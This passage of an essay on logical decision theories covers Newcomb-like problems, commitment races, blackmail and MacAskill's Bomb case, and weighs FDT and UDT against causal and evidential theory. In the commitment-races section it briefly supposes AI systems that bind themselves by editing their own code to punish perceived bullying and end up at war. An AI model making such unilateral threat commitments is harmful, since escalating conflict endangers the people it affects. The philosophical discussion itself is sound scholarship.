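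- A UDT agent can study its own source code to work out how its choices correlate with those of others. People can't do this, and it is unclear what they should do instead.
- Game theory becomes more confusing when players reason this way.

Dai's example of the last problem is a population of mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents, paired at random to play the prisoner's dilemma once. Nobody can tell the two kinds apart. With the payoffs from the first section and 99% UDT agents, a UDT agent that cooperates expects $990,000. A CDT agent defects and expects

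0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000

The UDT agents would do worse if they all defected, since each would then get $1,000. They should keep cooperating as long as they make up more than a thousandth of the population, but throughout that range each CDT agent gets $1,000 more than each UDT agent. Dai asks what this implies but doesn't answer.

### Choosing not to learn

If learning something can make an agent exploitable, the agent might do better not to learn it. In the transparent boxes problem described earlier, an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold, but an updateless agent has no use for one because it can always ignore what it sees. Defenders of FDT claim more generally that information never has negative value for an FDT agent.

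In a reply to Soto, Yudkowsky says that an updateless agent reacts to news as its past self would have wanted, so it doesn't need to stay ignorant unless it faces a perverse agent that punishes others for having learned something, at a cost to itself. Soto agrees that an updateless agent can safely look, and says that describing it as scared of information was a caricature. They disagree about when the agent's actions should depend on what it sees.

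The claim about information assumes that looking does not itself lower the agent's payoff, and that the agent still judges policies by the same prior after it has looked. The repairs drop the second assumption. When a normal driver makes an open-minded Alice think of crazy drivers, the thought lowers her payoff by 1.

The agent that updates only on its calculations has a similar problem. Suppose it can sign a contract to pay before a counterlogical mugging. If it signs before it calculates the digit, it expects $4,950. If it calculates first and finds a 1, it will refuse to sign. Omega can predict this, so it won't pay the agent if the digit is 0. Calculating first therefore costs the agent $4,950 on average, so it has a reason to commit before it calculates.

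### Commitment races

When several agents have such a reason at once, they are in what *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) calls a commitment race. In Chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver can still steer, because the other driver must then swerve to avoid a crash. More generally, agents that care only about consequences will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to credible threats themselves. Each agent therefore gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to.

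"Before" here refers to the order of a driver's reasoning, not to clock time. A driver who works out, without seeing anything, that the other driver has probably thrown away the steering wheel will swerve, unless they committed to driving straight before thinking about this.

The danger is that both drivers commit. Suppose each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other has also committed, and otherwise expects the other to swerve. With Alice's payoffs, committing is worth −0.5 and giving way is worth −1, so both commit and get −10. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them, but have slightly different standards for what counts as a fair demand. When they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they go to war.

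One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this problem and think for longer. Kokotajlo replies that they would all benefit if everyone waited, but each does better by committing slightly sooner than the rest. Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. But a program may be able to bind itself just by altering its code, and it may have less reason than a person to worry about its reputation. Kokotajlo is not certain that this is a big problem.

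Updatelessness does remove one cause of these races. A UDT agent doesn't give way merely because it has learned of a commitment. It stands firm if a policy of standing firm would have deterred the other side. A rival who can predict this gains nothing by committing first, and the UDT agent doesn't need to avoid learning what the rival has done.

But two UDT agents can still crash. Each chooses its policy using its prior about the other. If each starts out giving only a 5% chance that the other will stand firm whatever happens, both stand firm, even when they see each other coming.

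An agent can reduce this risk by thinking about its rival for longer before it settles on a prior. If it then works out that the rival has already settled on daring, its best policy under the improved prior is to swerve. The agent that settles on its prior sooner therefore gets its way, so agents still have an incentive to commit early. Updatelessness mostly turns the race to commit into a race to settle on a prior. Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making many commitments at once, and Macé and colleagues worry that early AI systems will be under pressure to become updateless before they have thought of everything relevant. Open-minded agents could correct some of these early mistakes, but a rival that can predict their corrections has a reason to dare.

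The race would be harmless if agents' priors led them to compatible policies. According to Soto, Yudkowsky expects this of highly intelligent agents. Soto is doubtful, because greater intelligence makes it easier to beat a human at Go but not to beat a copy of oneself. More capable agents find better ways to cooperate but also better ways to get a little more than their share, and Soto has seen no convincing argument that cooperation will improve faster.

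## Whether success shows that a choice is rational

Supporters of logical decision theories defend them mostly by their results. Agents that take one box, pay the driver and cooperate with their twins get more of what they want than CDT agents do. For FDT, the argument has three steps:

1. In fair problems, FDT agents get at least as much utility as agents that follow any rival theory, and often more.
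2. The correct theory of rational choice is the one whose followers get the most utility in fair problems.
3. So FDT is the correct theory of rational choice.

A second argument is based on precommitment. Even CDT agents want to bind themselves to take one box, and if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should be rational to do it without being bound.

### Rewards for irrationality

The second step is older than FDT. One-boxers have long asked why two-boxers aren't rich if two-boxers are so smart. Gibbard and Harper replied in 1978 that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will be rich. Lewis added in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million", because the most they could get when they chose was the $1,000 they took.

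Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. A one-boxer usually chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and a two-boxer between nothing and $1,000. The one-boxer has better options but picks the worse one.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a predictor could reward a bad theory. They imagine one who pays only people who follow the rule of always choosing the act that comes first in the alphabet. The money would be no reason to think the rule rational. But this predictor bases payment on how people decide, while Newcomb's predictor bases it only on what they will do, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box, for whatever reason. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, makes the same point and concludes that two-boxers should accept that rational people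 sometimes end up poorer.

Lewis also asked whether one-boxers must admit that a predictor could reward irrationality. Suppose a predictor announces that she will leave a million for anyone she expects to make the choice that EDT forbids. If an EDT agent believes her, making that choice would be strong evidence that the million is there, so EDT would recommend it. The choice would then be both forbidden and recommended, which is impossible. An EDT agent therefore never expects to be poorer for following EDT, whereas a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem expects to be poorer for following CDT. Lewis called the result a standoff because each side can consistently keep its own view of whether the one-boxers' wealth proves anything.

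Much the same holds for FDT. If a prediction depends on the output of an agent's decision function, any reward for an output is a reason to give it. So, unsurprisingly, FDT agents do well when success is measured by what follows from each output. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), an essay by a critic who leans towards CDT, objects that every theory can claim this kind of success. CDT agents do what causes the most utility, and EDT agents do what predicts the most utility, so FDT's supporters can't assume that their measure is the right one.

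### Testing theories instead of acts

Greene defends the second step by comparing decision theorists to researchers who test drugs. Both should vary one thing, hold fixed whatever it doesn't affect, and observe the result. If decision theorists vary the act in Newcomb's problem, they hold the contents of the boxes fixed, and taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. If they vary the theory, they give one group of agents a theory that recommends taking one box and another group a theory that recommends taking both. The predictor then studies the agents, and most of the first group get $1 million.

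Both results are correct, so the dispute is about which experiment measures rationality. Greene favours the second. Bad luck, false beliefs and limited abilities can keep people from their goals, but it would be odd if being rational did too. A causal theorist can answer that the second experiment shows which theory to give people before the predictor studies them, but that someone already facing the boxes needs the result of the first.

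The drug-trial comparison does answer one objection in the 2026 essay, that EDT agents do best in the smoking lesion problem because people who smoke less are healthier on average. If researchers assigned theories at random, the lesion would be equally common in every group. The EDT agents would get cancer as often as the FDT agents and would miss the $1,000 benefit of smoking.

But the comparison supports less than FDT's defenders want. If the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, the theory the agent later adopts cannot affect it. Greene says that a test of such a case would measure whatever produced the agent, not the agent's own rationality. An FDT agent would still take one box if the predictor had worked through the agent's decision procedure.

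### Whose results to count

In *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer points to another two-boxer who got lucky and became richer than any one-boxer. The one-boxer replies that they should compare average winnings over many rounds. This reply is reasonable, but an average depends on which people and situations it includes.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example involving blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each, unless the agent sends her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Among agents that receive her letter, those that pay lose $1,000 and those that refuse lose $1,000,000. But she rarely writes to agents that would refuse. If she wrongly expects such an agent to pay with probability e, the average losses are:

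Pay: $1,000

Refuse: e × $1,000,000

If e is below one in a thousand, refusing is better on average, and an FDT agent refuses even after receiving the letter.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But Schwarz thinks it is fairer to compare what agents get in the same range of situations, however those situations came about. By that measure, selfish CDT agents generally do better. MacAskill's Bomb case, in the next section, makes the same comparison with the agent's life at stake.

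One reader objected that an agent that would refuse can never receive a letter from a perfect predictor, so there is no such situation to compare. Schwarz replied that the predictors in these examples are fallible. Schwarz also admits having no proof that this test is better. The test measures how well someone chooses from the options they have, which is what the causal theorist already cared about.

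In another of Schwarz's cases, Procreation, which agents do better depends on whom one counts. Someone is deciding whether to have children. Having them would make the person miserable, though a miserable life would still be better than never existing. Their father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, they would probably not exist, so an FDT agent has children and is miserable. Among people who exist, CDT agents have better lives. The FDT agent's choice looks better only if one also counts the possible people who would never have been born, and it is hard to say that those people have been unsuccessful.

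### What makes a problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They admit that this definition is informal and that they don't yet know how to define optimality for decision theories.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a game that poses a problem for the definition of fairness. Someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes any player who does the same thing as the copy. The penalty depends only on what the player does, so the game seems fair. Yet an FDT agent always matches its copy and loses, while agents that follow other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares think one should compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent playing against a copy of itself. But they have no general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into the corresponding problem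 for another.

The game is less damaging if players can toss coins. An FDT agent would then toss one, because doing so would make it match its copy only half the time. Its copy would toss one too, so nobody could predict the copy's act or do better than even odds. But a theory's success in fair problems shouldn't depend on whether a coin is available.

Schwarz objects to the word "depends". If it means evidential dependence, EDT agents will often do better than FDT agents. If it means dependence on what the agent can affect, a causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz concludes that there may be a reading on which FDT agents do best in many fair problems, but that this reading is "tailored to FDT".

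Greene's simpler test is that the conditions for reward and punishment must not refer to the agent's decision theory. If someone poisons only the patients who take a flu drug, their deaths don't show that the drug fails to treat flu. The test rules out some of the examples in the 2026 essay, such as a government that tortures anyone who believes FDT, but not the copying game, in which the penalty depends on what the player does rather than on the player's theory.

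### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz gives a harder example, Newcomb's Revenge, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. An agent again faces a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. A demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, and an FDT agent does. But if the demon predicts correctly, people who would take one box in the original problem get $1,000, and people who would take both get $1,001,000.

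Yudkowsky and Soares would call Newcomb's Revenge unfair, because the payoff depends on behaviour in a different problem. Schwarz sees no relevant difference between it and Newcomb's original problem, since each predictor favours people with a certain disposition. But the original predictor responds to the choice the agent is now making, while in Newcomb's Revenge nothing the agent might do with the boxes in front of it bears on whether one of them contains a million.

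A UDT agent can't give this reply. It pays Omega because of what Omega would have done had the coin landed the other way, so it already accepts that its response to one situation can determine its payoff in another. Newcomb's Revenge is therefore fair by the updateless standard described earlier.

But a UDT agent can take both problems into account when it chooses its policy. Let n be the prior probability of facing Newcomb's problem and r that of facing Newcomb's Revenge. If both predictors are perfect and the agent always takes both boxes in the second problem, its choice in the first is worth:

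One box: n × $1,000,000 + r × $1,000

Both boxes: n × $1,000 + r × $1,001,000

The agent should take one box if 999n is greater than 1,000r, that is, if Newcomb's problem is at least very slightly more likely than its revenge. This choice gives the agent the highest expected payoff under its prior, but whether one-boxers actually get rich depends on which predictors the world contains.

One reader replied to Schwarz that people constantly judge one another's character before offering trust, which resembles Newcomb's problem, whereas demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz answered that such everyday cases resemble Newcomb's problem only if people care only about money or the like, and that real people also care about each other, their reputations and doing the right thing.

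An agent with those other concerns could get the same benefits without following FDT. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a CDT agent that cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own, and therefore cooperates. Another CDT agent is too proud to submit to blackmail, so blackmailers leave it alone. Schwarz would build such an agent to succeed in a world like ours, even though it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This undercuts the claim that people need FDT to do well socially, but it doesn't settle what an agent that cares only about money should do.

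### A simulated population

Greene's *Rationality and Success* (2013) predicts that, given enough time and variety, people will gradually adopt norms that reliably bring success, because other norms keep hurting their followers. Topper's *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) tests a similar idea in computer simulations where agents that earn more are more likely to reproduce.

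The first simulation used a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other got 1. The population of 10,000 began with equal numbers of FDT agents, agents that always cooperated and agents that always defected. The agents that always defected stood in for CDT agents. Before each game, each player received a signal of the other's type that was 90% accurate. After every 100 rounds, 1% of the population reproduced, 1% died and 0.1% switched to a random type.

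At first, FDT agents cooperated only with players who seemed to be FDT agents. In the first generation, they averaged 6.8 per game, against 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators. FDT agents came to dominate the population. They also did so when defectors began with a large majority, as long as some agents switched type at random. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents. They began to win when it was right about 65% of the time.

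These results depend on the signal. If players had no signal and the population contained only FDT agents and defectors, FDT agents would cooperate whenever they were a majority. Each defector would then earn 3 more than each FDT agent, as in Dai's mixed population, and defectors would spread.

The signal also reveals a player's type but not its next move. A player that sent the same signals as an FDT agent but always defected would average 9.4 against FDT agents, while FDT agents average 6.7 against each other. A simple program that sent those signals and cooperated only with players who seemed to be FDT agents would do exactly as well as an FDT agent, without considering what its decision function might output. The simulation therefore shows that players do well by cooperating selectively and being recognizable as players who do so, but it gives little reason to think that they must reason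 as FDT agents do.

Topper's second simulation used the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who was right 99% of the time. An FDT agent averages 9,910 per game and a CDT agent averages 1,100, so FDT agents quickly took over. This predictor does respond to what agents will do, so the comparison is cleaner. But the result follows from the two averages, which causal theorists don't dispute. When Topper drew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT agents quickly took over in three of six runs.

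In the third game, players guess a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average guess wins. With equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and random guessers, the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right, and the CDT agents guess 23.68. But Topper had the CDT agents ignore one another when estimating the average, and acknowledges that this is a shallow model of them. A CDT agent can predict what similar agents will guess without believing that it influences them. If the CDT agents did that, both groups would guess 20, which would be exactly right.

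Evolution can also favor traits that have nothing to do with rationality. Simulations like these can support the first step of the argument, though only for the environments they include, but they can't support the second step.

### From binding oneself to acting unbound

The argument from precommitment seems to avoid these disputes about measurement because it starts from something CDT agents accept. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent two binding contracts, one to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the other not to smoke in the lesion problem. If the agent gets the offers early enough, it signs the first and rejects the second, because only the first improves its chance of getting a million. So by CDT's own standards, the difference between predictors and lesions matters before the choice.

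Schwarz agrees that it is rational to bind oneself in advance, but does not agree that this makes it rational to decide to take one box later. A person who has bound themselves becomes a kind of automaton that carries out the plan. They may rationally end up taking one box without rationally deciding to at that moment.

A good reason to bind oneself to an act is not always a reason to do it unbound. If a shop gives $20 to anyone who signs an agreement to come back next week, signing may be sensible, but someone who never signed has no reason to return. A defender of FDT can answer that the shop pays for the signature, whereas Newcomb's predictor pays anyone she expects to take one box, whether or not they signed anything. This is a real difference, but it returns us to the original question of whether an accurate prediction of an act gives the agent a reason to do it after the predictor has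 left.

As Greene points out, one-boxing is the better plan before the prediction and two-boxing is the better plan after it, but Gauthier's early theory doesn't specify when the imagined binding takes place. McClennen's resolute chooser sticks to plans it has actually made, so it takes both boxes if nobody warned it about the predictor.

Meacham's agent uses the plan that looks best by its initial beliefs, before it has any evidence. In the causal version of the theory, the agent should plan to take both boxes if its initial probability that the predictor has yet to make her prediction is below about one in a thousand. But it is hard to see what an agent with no evidence should believe about today's date. An FDT agent doesn't need such a belief, because it treats the prediction as depending on its output no matter when the predictor makes it. However, this relies on counterpossibles, which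 the causal version avoids.

### Which agent to be and what to do

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a robber who threatens a man's family to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer move him and the robber has no reason to carry them out. Parfit concludes that taking the drug was rational, but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational. On this view, a disposition can be worth having even though the acts it leads to are irrational.

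*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* uses this distinction to argue against Yudkowsky's method of seeing which agents leave with the most money and inferring from them what is reasonable. Someone might reward people for honestly believing the conclusion of a fallacious argument, but the argument would still be fallacious.

That example resembles the alphabet rule because the reward depends on how people reason, but Parfit's robber cares only about what the man will do. If the robber could predict this well enough, an FDT agent would resist the threats without the drug and consider it rational to do so. So both sides can agree on which disposition the man should want while disagreeing about whether the resulting acts are rational.

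Schwarz describes the usual case for FDT as an answer to an engineer's question about which decision rule to build into an agent so that it gets the most utility over its lifetime. The 2026 essay goes further and says that a decision theory concerns which choices are rational, not how to program an AI system. It accepts that something like FDT may describe the dispositions a person would want, but holds that once a blackmailer has made a threat, paying $100 to avoid ruin is still sensible.

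One reader objected that this wins the dispute by defining rationality in a way that excludes FDT. The objection has some force, since the two sides disagree about exactly what to do after a prediction. But it applies equally to anyone who defines rationality as whatever makes agents rich.

The essay also argues that FDT can't bring anyone the most utility because it gives almost no definite advice without an account of how algorithms depend on one another. This is a good objection to sweeping claims about performance, though the essay makes an exception for algorithms whose outputs always match. Another reader, who accepts a theory of this kind, agreed that describing agents as changing the past is a mistake, but thought critics should acknowledge the approach's important ideas.

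### Commitment to one's past self

One proposal for ending the stalemate is to stop calling FDT and UDT decision theories. A decision theory would cover which choices are rational, and a separate "commitment theory" would cover how people should bind their future selves. A person would make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Once in the city, the hitchhiker may agree that paying is irrational but pay anyway, out of loyalty to the self who needed the ride.

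This makes the behaviour easier to understand. People sometimes keep resolutions because breaking them would feel like a betrayal, and they don't have to believe they are changing the past. It also lets a causal theorist accept much of what FDT recommends.

According to the proposal, the general commitment is good by definition. This isn't true for a CDT agent, because a commitment, like an edit to the agent's code, can't influence predictions that others have already made. The proposed answer is that hardly anyone has yet predicted people in enough detail for this to matter. That may be true of people, but it is less plausible for a program if someone has kept its old code.

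Commitment theory must also specify which commitments would have been good, so it still needs a prior and an account of which other agents reason in the same way. It also gives up the claim, important to FDT's defenders, that the hitchhiker has a reason to pay even if it never made a commitment. The proposal's author doubts that one can avoid such claims in the end, and prefers the view that paying is rational.

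In the discussion of the 2026 essay, a reader raised a related question about arguments that CDT agents should adopt FDT. If a person can bind themselves just by deciding to follow FDT, they should also be able to do so just by resolving to pay the driver. A CDT agent that can do this doesn't need FDT to get a ride out of the desert, and one that can't won't get a ride by deciding to follow FDT either.

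## Recommendations that strike many people as wrong

The hitchhiker who pays the driver loses $1,000 but is alive because of a policy of paying. An FDT agent gives up far more in other cases and gets nothing in return. In the critics' best examples, the agent knows exactly what each option will bring and still picks the worse one.

### The blackmail letter

The mildest case is the blackmail program from the previous section, which Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail. Paying costs the agent $1,000 and exposure costs it $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only payment can stop it, so CDT and EDT agents pay.

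An FDT agent refuses, as long as the blackmailer wrongly expects such agents to pay less than 0.1% of the time.

Yudkowsky and Soares use an error rate of 0.09%, which makes the average loss from refusing $900. They add that the agent would pay at 0.011%, but this must be a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110 on average. At 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and the agent would pay.

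Suppose 100,000 agents each meet a blackmailer with the 0.09% error rate, and all of them would refuse to pay. About 90 of them get letters, and together they lose $90 million. If all 100,000 would pay, they would lose $100 million. Refusing saves $100 per agent on average, but it ruins about 90 of them.

An FDT agent that is one of the 90 still refuses to pay after receiving the letter. It can infer that the blackmailer has misjudged it, and it knows that paying $1,000 would now save it $1,000,000. But even with the letter in hand, it imagines that it would get a letter every time if it paid and almost never if it refused.

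In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz lowers the blackmailer's demand to $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the agent is certain it will never face anything similar again, so refusing sends no signal to future blackmailers. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

If exposure still costs $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay the $1 only if the blackmailer errs less than once in a million cases. With an error rate of one in ten million, a policy of refusing costs 10 cents on average, so the agent accepts ruin to follow a policy that saves it an average of 90 cents compared with paying. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

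The same arithmetic makes the case less relevant to ordinary life. If more than one blackmailer in a thousand writes without trying to predict the reply, and the agent can't tell which kind has written to it, an agent that would refuse gets too many letters for refusing to be worthwhile. An FDT agent therefore pays the $1,000. Few real blackmailers could keep their mistakes below one in a thousand.

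### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, which will burn the agent slowly to death if it takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to see which box it would choose. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and put nothing there if she predicted that it would take Left. She errs once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. The agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

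CDT and EDT agents pay the $100 and live. To see what an FDT agent does, let D be how bad the death is, measured in dollars, and assume that the predictor considered what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. If its output is "Left", she foresees that and leaves the box empty in all but one case in 10²⁴. If its output is "Right", she almost always plants the bomb, and the agent pays. The average losses are:

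Left: D / 10²⁴

Right: $100 (very nearly)

The agent takes Left unless D is more than 10²⁶ dollars, about a trillion times the world's annual economic output. If D is $10 million, a policy of taking Left costs the agent far less than a trillionth of a cent on average. If an agent holds that no sum of money justifies any risk of such a death, FDT would recommend Right, but that agent would also have to refuse to cross a road to collect $100.

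The recommendation depends on the predictor's extraordinary accuracy. If D is $10 million, the two boxes are equally good when she errs about once in 100,000 cases. With the 99% accurate predictor from earlier sections, Left would cost $100,000 on average and Right $99, so an FDT agent would take Right.

Doubt about the story has the same effect. An FDT agent takes Right if its prior gives more than one chance in 100,000 that the predictor is a fraud who puts a bomb in Left whatever the agent would do. In the discussion below *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), Said Achmiz remarks that someone looking at a real bomb should doubt the predictor's record long before doubting the bomb. An FDT agent with ordinary doubts would therefore take Right, but the agent in MacAskill's example has no such doubts.

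### What the predictor imagined

Achmiz's own policy is to take Left unless there is a bomb in it. Whether this works depends on a detail that MacAskill leaves open. Wei Dai, commenting on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, asks what the simulated agent sees in Left. The two possible answers give different results:

| Policy | Simulated agent sees a bomb | Simulated agent sees no bomb |
|---|---|---|
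| Always take Left | burns to death once in 10²⁴ cases | burns to death once in 10²⁴ cases |
| Always take Right | always pays $100 | always pays $100 |
| Take Right only on seeing a bomb | almost always pays $100 | pays $100 once in 10²⁴ cases |

If the simulated agent sees no bomb, the prediction is about what the agent does when Left is empty, so the agent's response to a bomb doesn't affect whether there is one. Achmiz's policy is then clearly the best one, and FDT and UDT agents adopt it and avoid burning.

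If the simulated agent sees a bomb, the predictor learns that an agent with Achmiz's policy would take Right. She therefore plants the bomb, and the agent almost always pays $100. This is the version in which an FDT agent takes Left and burns.

The note raises the same difficulty. If the predictor wrote it after making the prediction, and the simulated agent never saw a note, then the agent who reads the note is responding to something the predictor did not consider. That agent can take Right without having made the bomb any more likely.

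Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, rewrites the case to remove the ambiguity. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left, but need not simulate the agent to do so. Right contains a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up, and FDT still recommends Left.

### Procreation

Schwarz's Procreation replaces the predictor with a parent. The agent would be miserable with a child, but would rather be miserable than never have existed. Its father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT.

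Some invented numbers show how the calculation goes. Let a childless life be worth 100 to the agent, a miserable life with a child 20, and never existing 0. Let r be the probability that the father reached his decision by the same reasoning. If he didn't, assume that he would have had a child anyway. An FDT agent compares:

No child: (1 − r) × 100

Child: 20

If r is above 0.8, the agent has the child. For a CDT agent, nothing it does now can affect whether its father had children, so it compares 100 with 20 and does not have the child.

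The result depends on how the agent ranks never existing. If the agent scored never existing at 20 or more, an FDT agent would stay childless however closely its father's reasoning matched its own. Many people find their lives worth living but don't think that never existing would have been a loss to them. But Schwarz is free to stipulate what the agent values, and FDT does recommend a miserable life to an agent with the preferences he stipulates.

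A reader of *On Functional Decision Theory* objects that the story leads to an infinite regress. If the father had a child only because his own existence depended on the same reasoning, the grandfather must have done so too, and so on back. The first person in the family to follow FDT had a parent who followed some other theory. If he knew this, he had nothing to gain from having a child, so he would have stayed childless and the line would have ended with him.

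Schwarz replies that the cases are meant to involve uncertainty, and uncertainty does remove the contradiction. If nobody in the family knows how their own father reasoned, the first FDT agent has the same evidence as its descendants and has a child for the same reason they do.

### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill argues that FDT's recommendation in Bomb violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle that any decision theory should respect. Under this principle, an agent that is certain about the state of the world and about what each option will bring must choose the option with the highest utility. Expected utility is a method for dealing with uncertainty, so an agent that has none should not need it.

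An FDT agent also breaks this principle when it refuses to pay the blackmailer after receiving her letter, when it has a child in Procreation, and when it leaves the $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb's problem.

One might object that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything about the world. MacAskill answers that an agent is certain of whatever counts as its evidence, and that a similar principle would cover near-certainty. The second point is plausible because, if burning to death is as bad as losing $10 million, an agent that judges only by its present beliefs should pay the $100 unless it is more than 99.999% sure that the bomb is a fake.

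Several commenters reply that a hitchhiker who followed Guaranteed Payoffs would be left in the desert. Once in the city, the hitchhiker knows for certain that paying costs $1,000 and gains nothing, so the principle rules out paying. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay has therefore already rejected the principle.

Another commenter, Vaniver, describes a bet against a good predictor on a fair coin flip. The agent wins $2 if it calls the flip correctly and owes $1 if it doesn't, but the loser may back out. The predictor pays only if she expects the agent would have paid had it lost. An agent that always pays its losses gains 50 cents per flip on average. An agent that follows Guaranteed Payoffs backs out whenever it loses, so the predictor never pays it either.

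These cases show that following the principle can leave an agent worse off, but MacAskill accepts this. He holds that it can be right to be the sort of person who pays even though paying is irrational. The principle therefore can't serve as a neutral standard for judging the theories. It does describe what troubles people about Bomb, where the agent would give up its life.

### How unlikely the case is

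*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* supports taking Left partly because an agent that would take Left almost never finds a bomb there. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) also defends FDT's answer, starting from the premise that the prediction and the choice depend on the same decision procedure. Given that premise, all but one in every trillion trillion agents that would take Left keep both their lives and their $100.

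Vaniver compares the critics to people who hear of a plane crash and call the passengers fools for boarding. One should judge the passengers by what they knew when they boarded.

The comparison to flying fits adopting a policy better than choosing a box. Passengers in a falling plane usually have nothing left to decide, but an agent looking at the bomb can still avoid it for $100, like a passenger who can pay $100 to use a parachute. Nobody would criticize that passenger for boarding, but refusing the parachute would be strange. An FDT agent refuses it because a predictor has made the price of the flight depend on whether the agent would use one.

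A reader of Schmied's essay points out that the predictor has made a one-in-10²⁴ mistake only if the agent takes Left. An agent that is still deciding therefore can't dismiss its situation as nearly impossible unless it already assumes that it will take Left. It has good reason to expect the opposite, because an almost infallible predictor has told it that it will take Right.

The reply succeeds completely if the predictor is perfect, because an agent that would take Left could never see the bomb, and an agent that would refuse to pay could never receive the blackmail letter. A story in which those agents burn or lose $1,000,000 would contradict itself. MacAskill and Schwarz therefore both specify predictors who can err. If the agent is certain that such a predictor has erred, taking Left will still kill the agent, however unlikely the error was.

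Defenders of FDT can point out that the burning agent in Bomb is a rare exception among those that would take Left. This reply isn't available in Procreation, because an FDT agent there can expect to be miserable whenever it exists and faces the choice.

### Whether the agent is in the simulation

In MacAskill's version, the agent might wonder whether it is the real person or the simulation. If it is the simulation, it can take Left safely. The predictor will then leave the real box empty, and the real person will save $100.

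How much this helps depends on what the agent expects to do. If it expects to take Right, both the simulated agent and the real one see a bomb, so an agent that sees one is about equally likely to be either. Taking Left would save $100 if the agent is simulated and cost $10 million if it is real, so it takes Right. If it expects to take Left, the simulated agent still sees a bomb, but the real one almost never does. An agent that sees a bomb is then practically certain that it is the simulation, and it takes Left.

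So both choices are ratifiable, even for a CDT agent, as long as it cares what happens to the real person. The possibility of being simulated can make Left sensible without making Right a mistake.

The reply fails for agents that care only about themselves. Wei Dai describes a selfish agent that reasons that if it is the simulation, it will cease to exist as soon as it chooses, so its choice makes no difference to it. If it is real, taking Left will burn it to death. It concludes that it should take Right.

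A UDT agent can't reason like this, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, and nothing in a history marks one person as "me". Dai lists this difficulty about self-regarding values among UDT's open problems. Another commenter answers that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening their eyes. Dai agrees, but isn't sure what to say to someone who made no commitment and now wants to take Right.

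Vladimir Nesov makes a broader version of the reply in the discussion of *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*. A program has a definite output for an input even if nobody ever supplies that input. Likewise, there is a fact about what an agent would do on seeing a bomb, and a predictor can use that fact even if nobody ever sees one. Nesov concludes that the description of Bomb doesn't guarantee that the scene is real, because whether it is real depends partly on what the agent would do.

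Another participant illustrates this with a program that plays tit for tat, copying its opponent's previous move. Someone shows it a record of 100 rounds in which it always defected and its opponent always cooperated. The program can respond to this record, but the record cannot be genuine, because the program would not have played that way.

Achmiz answers that whatever is happening to a person is real by definition. Schwarz says something similar about blackmail. He is sure that he is the real Schwarz and that no choice could make the real Schwarz hypothetical. If the agent is certain of this, neither the simulation argument nor Nesov's version gives it a reason to take Left. Schmied's version of Bomb blocks the simulation argument more directly, since it does not require the predictor to simulate anyone.

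### Whether intuitions about Bomb are reliable

One commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* suspects that the example exploits a general weakness in how people think about tiny probabilities. The commenter describes a choice that doesn't involve FDT, in which pressing a button pays $100 but carries a one-in-10²⁴ chance of burning to death. The commenter expects most people to refuse, even though they accept many far larger risks every day.

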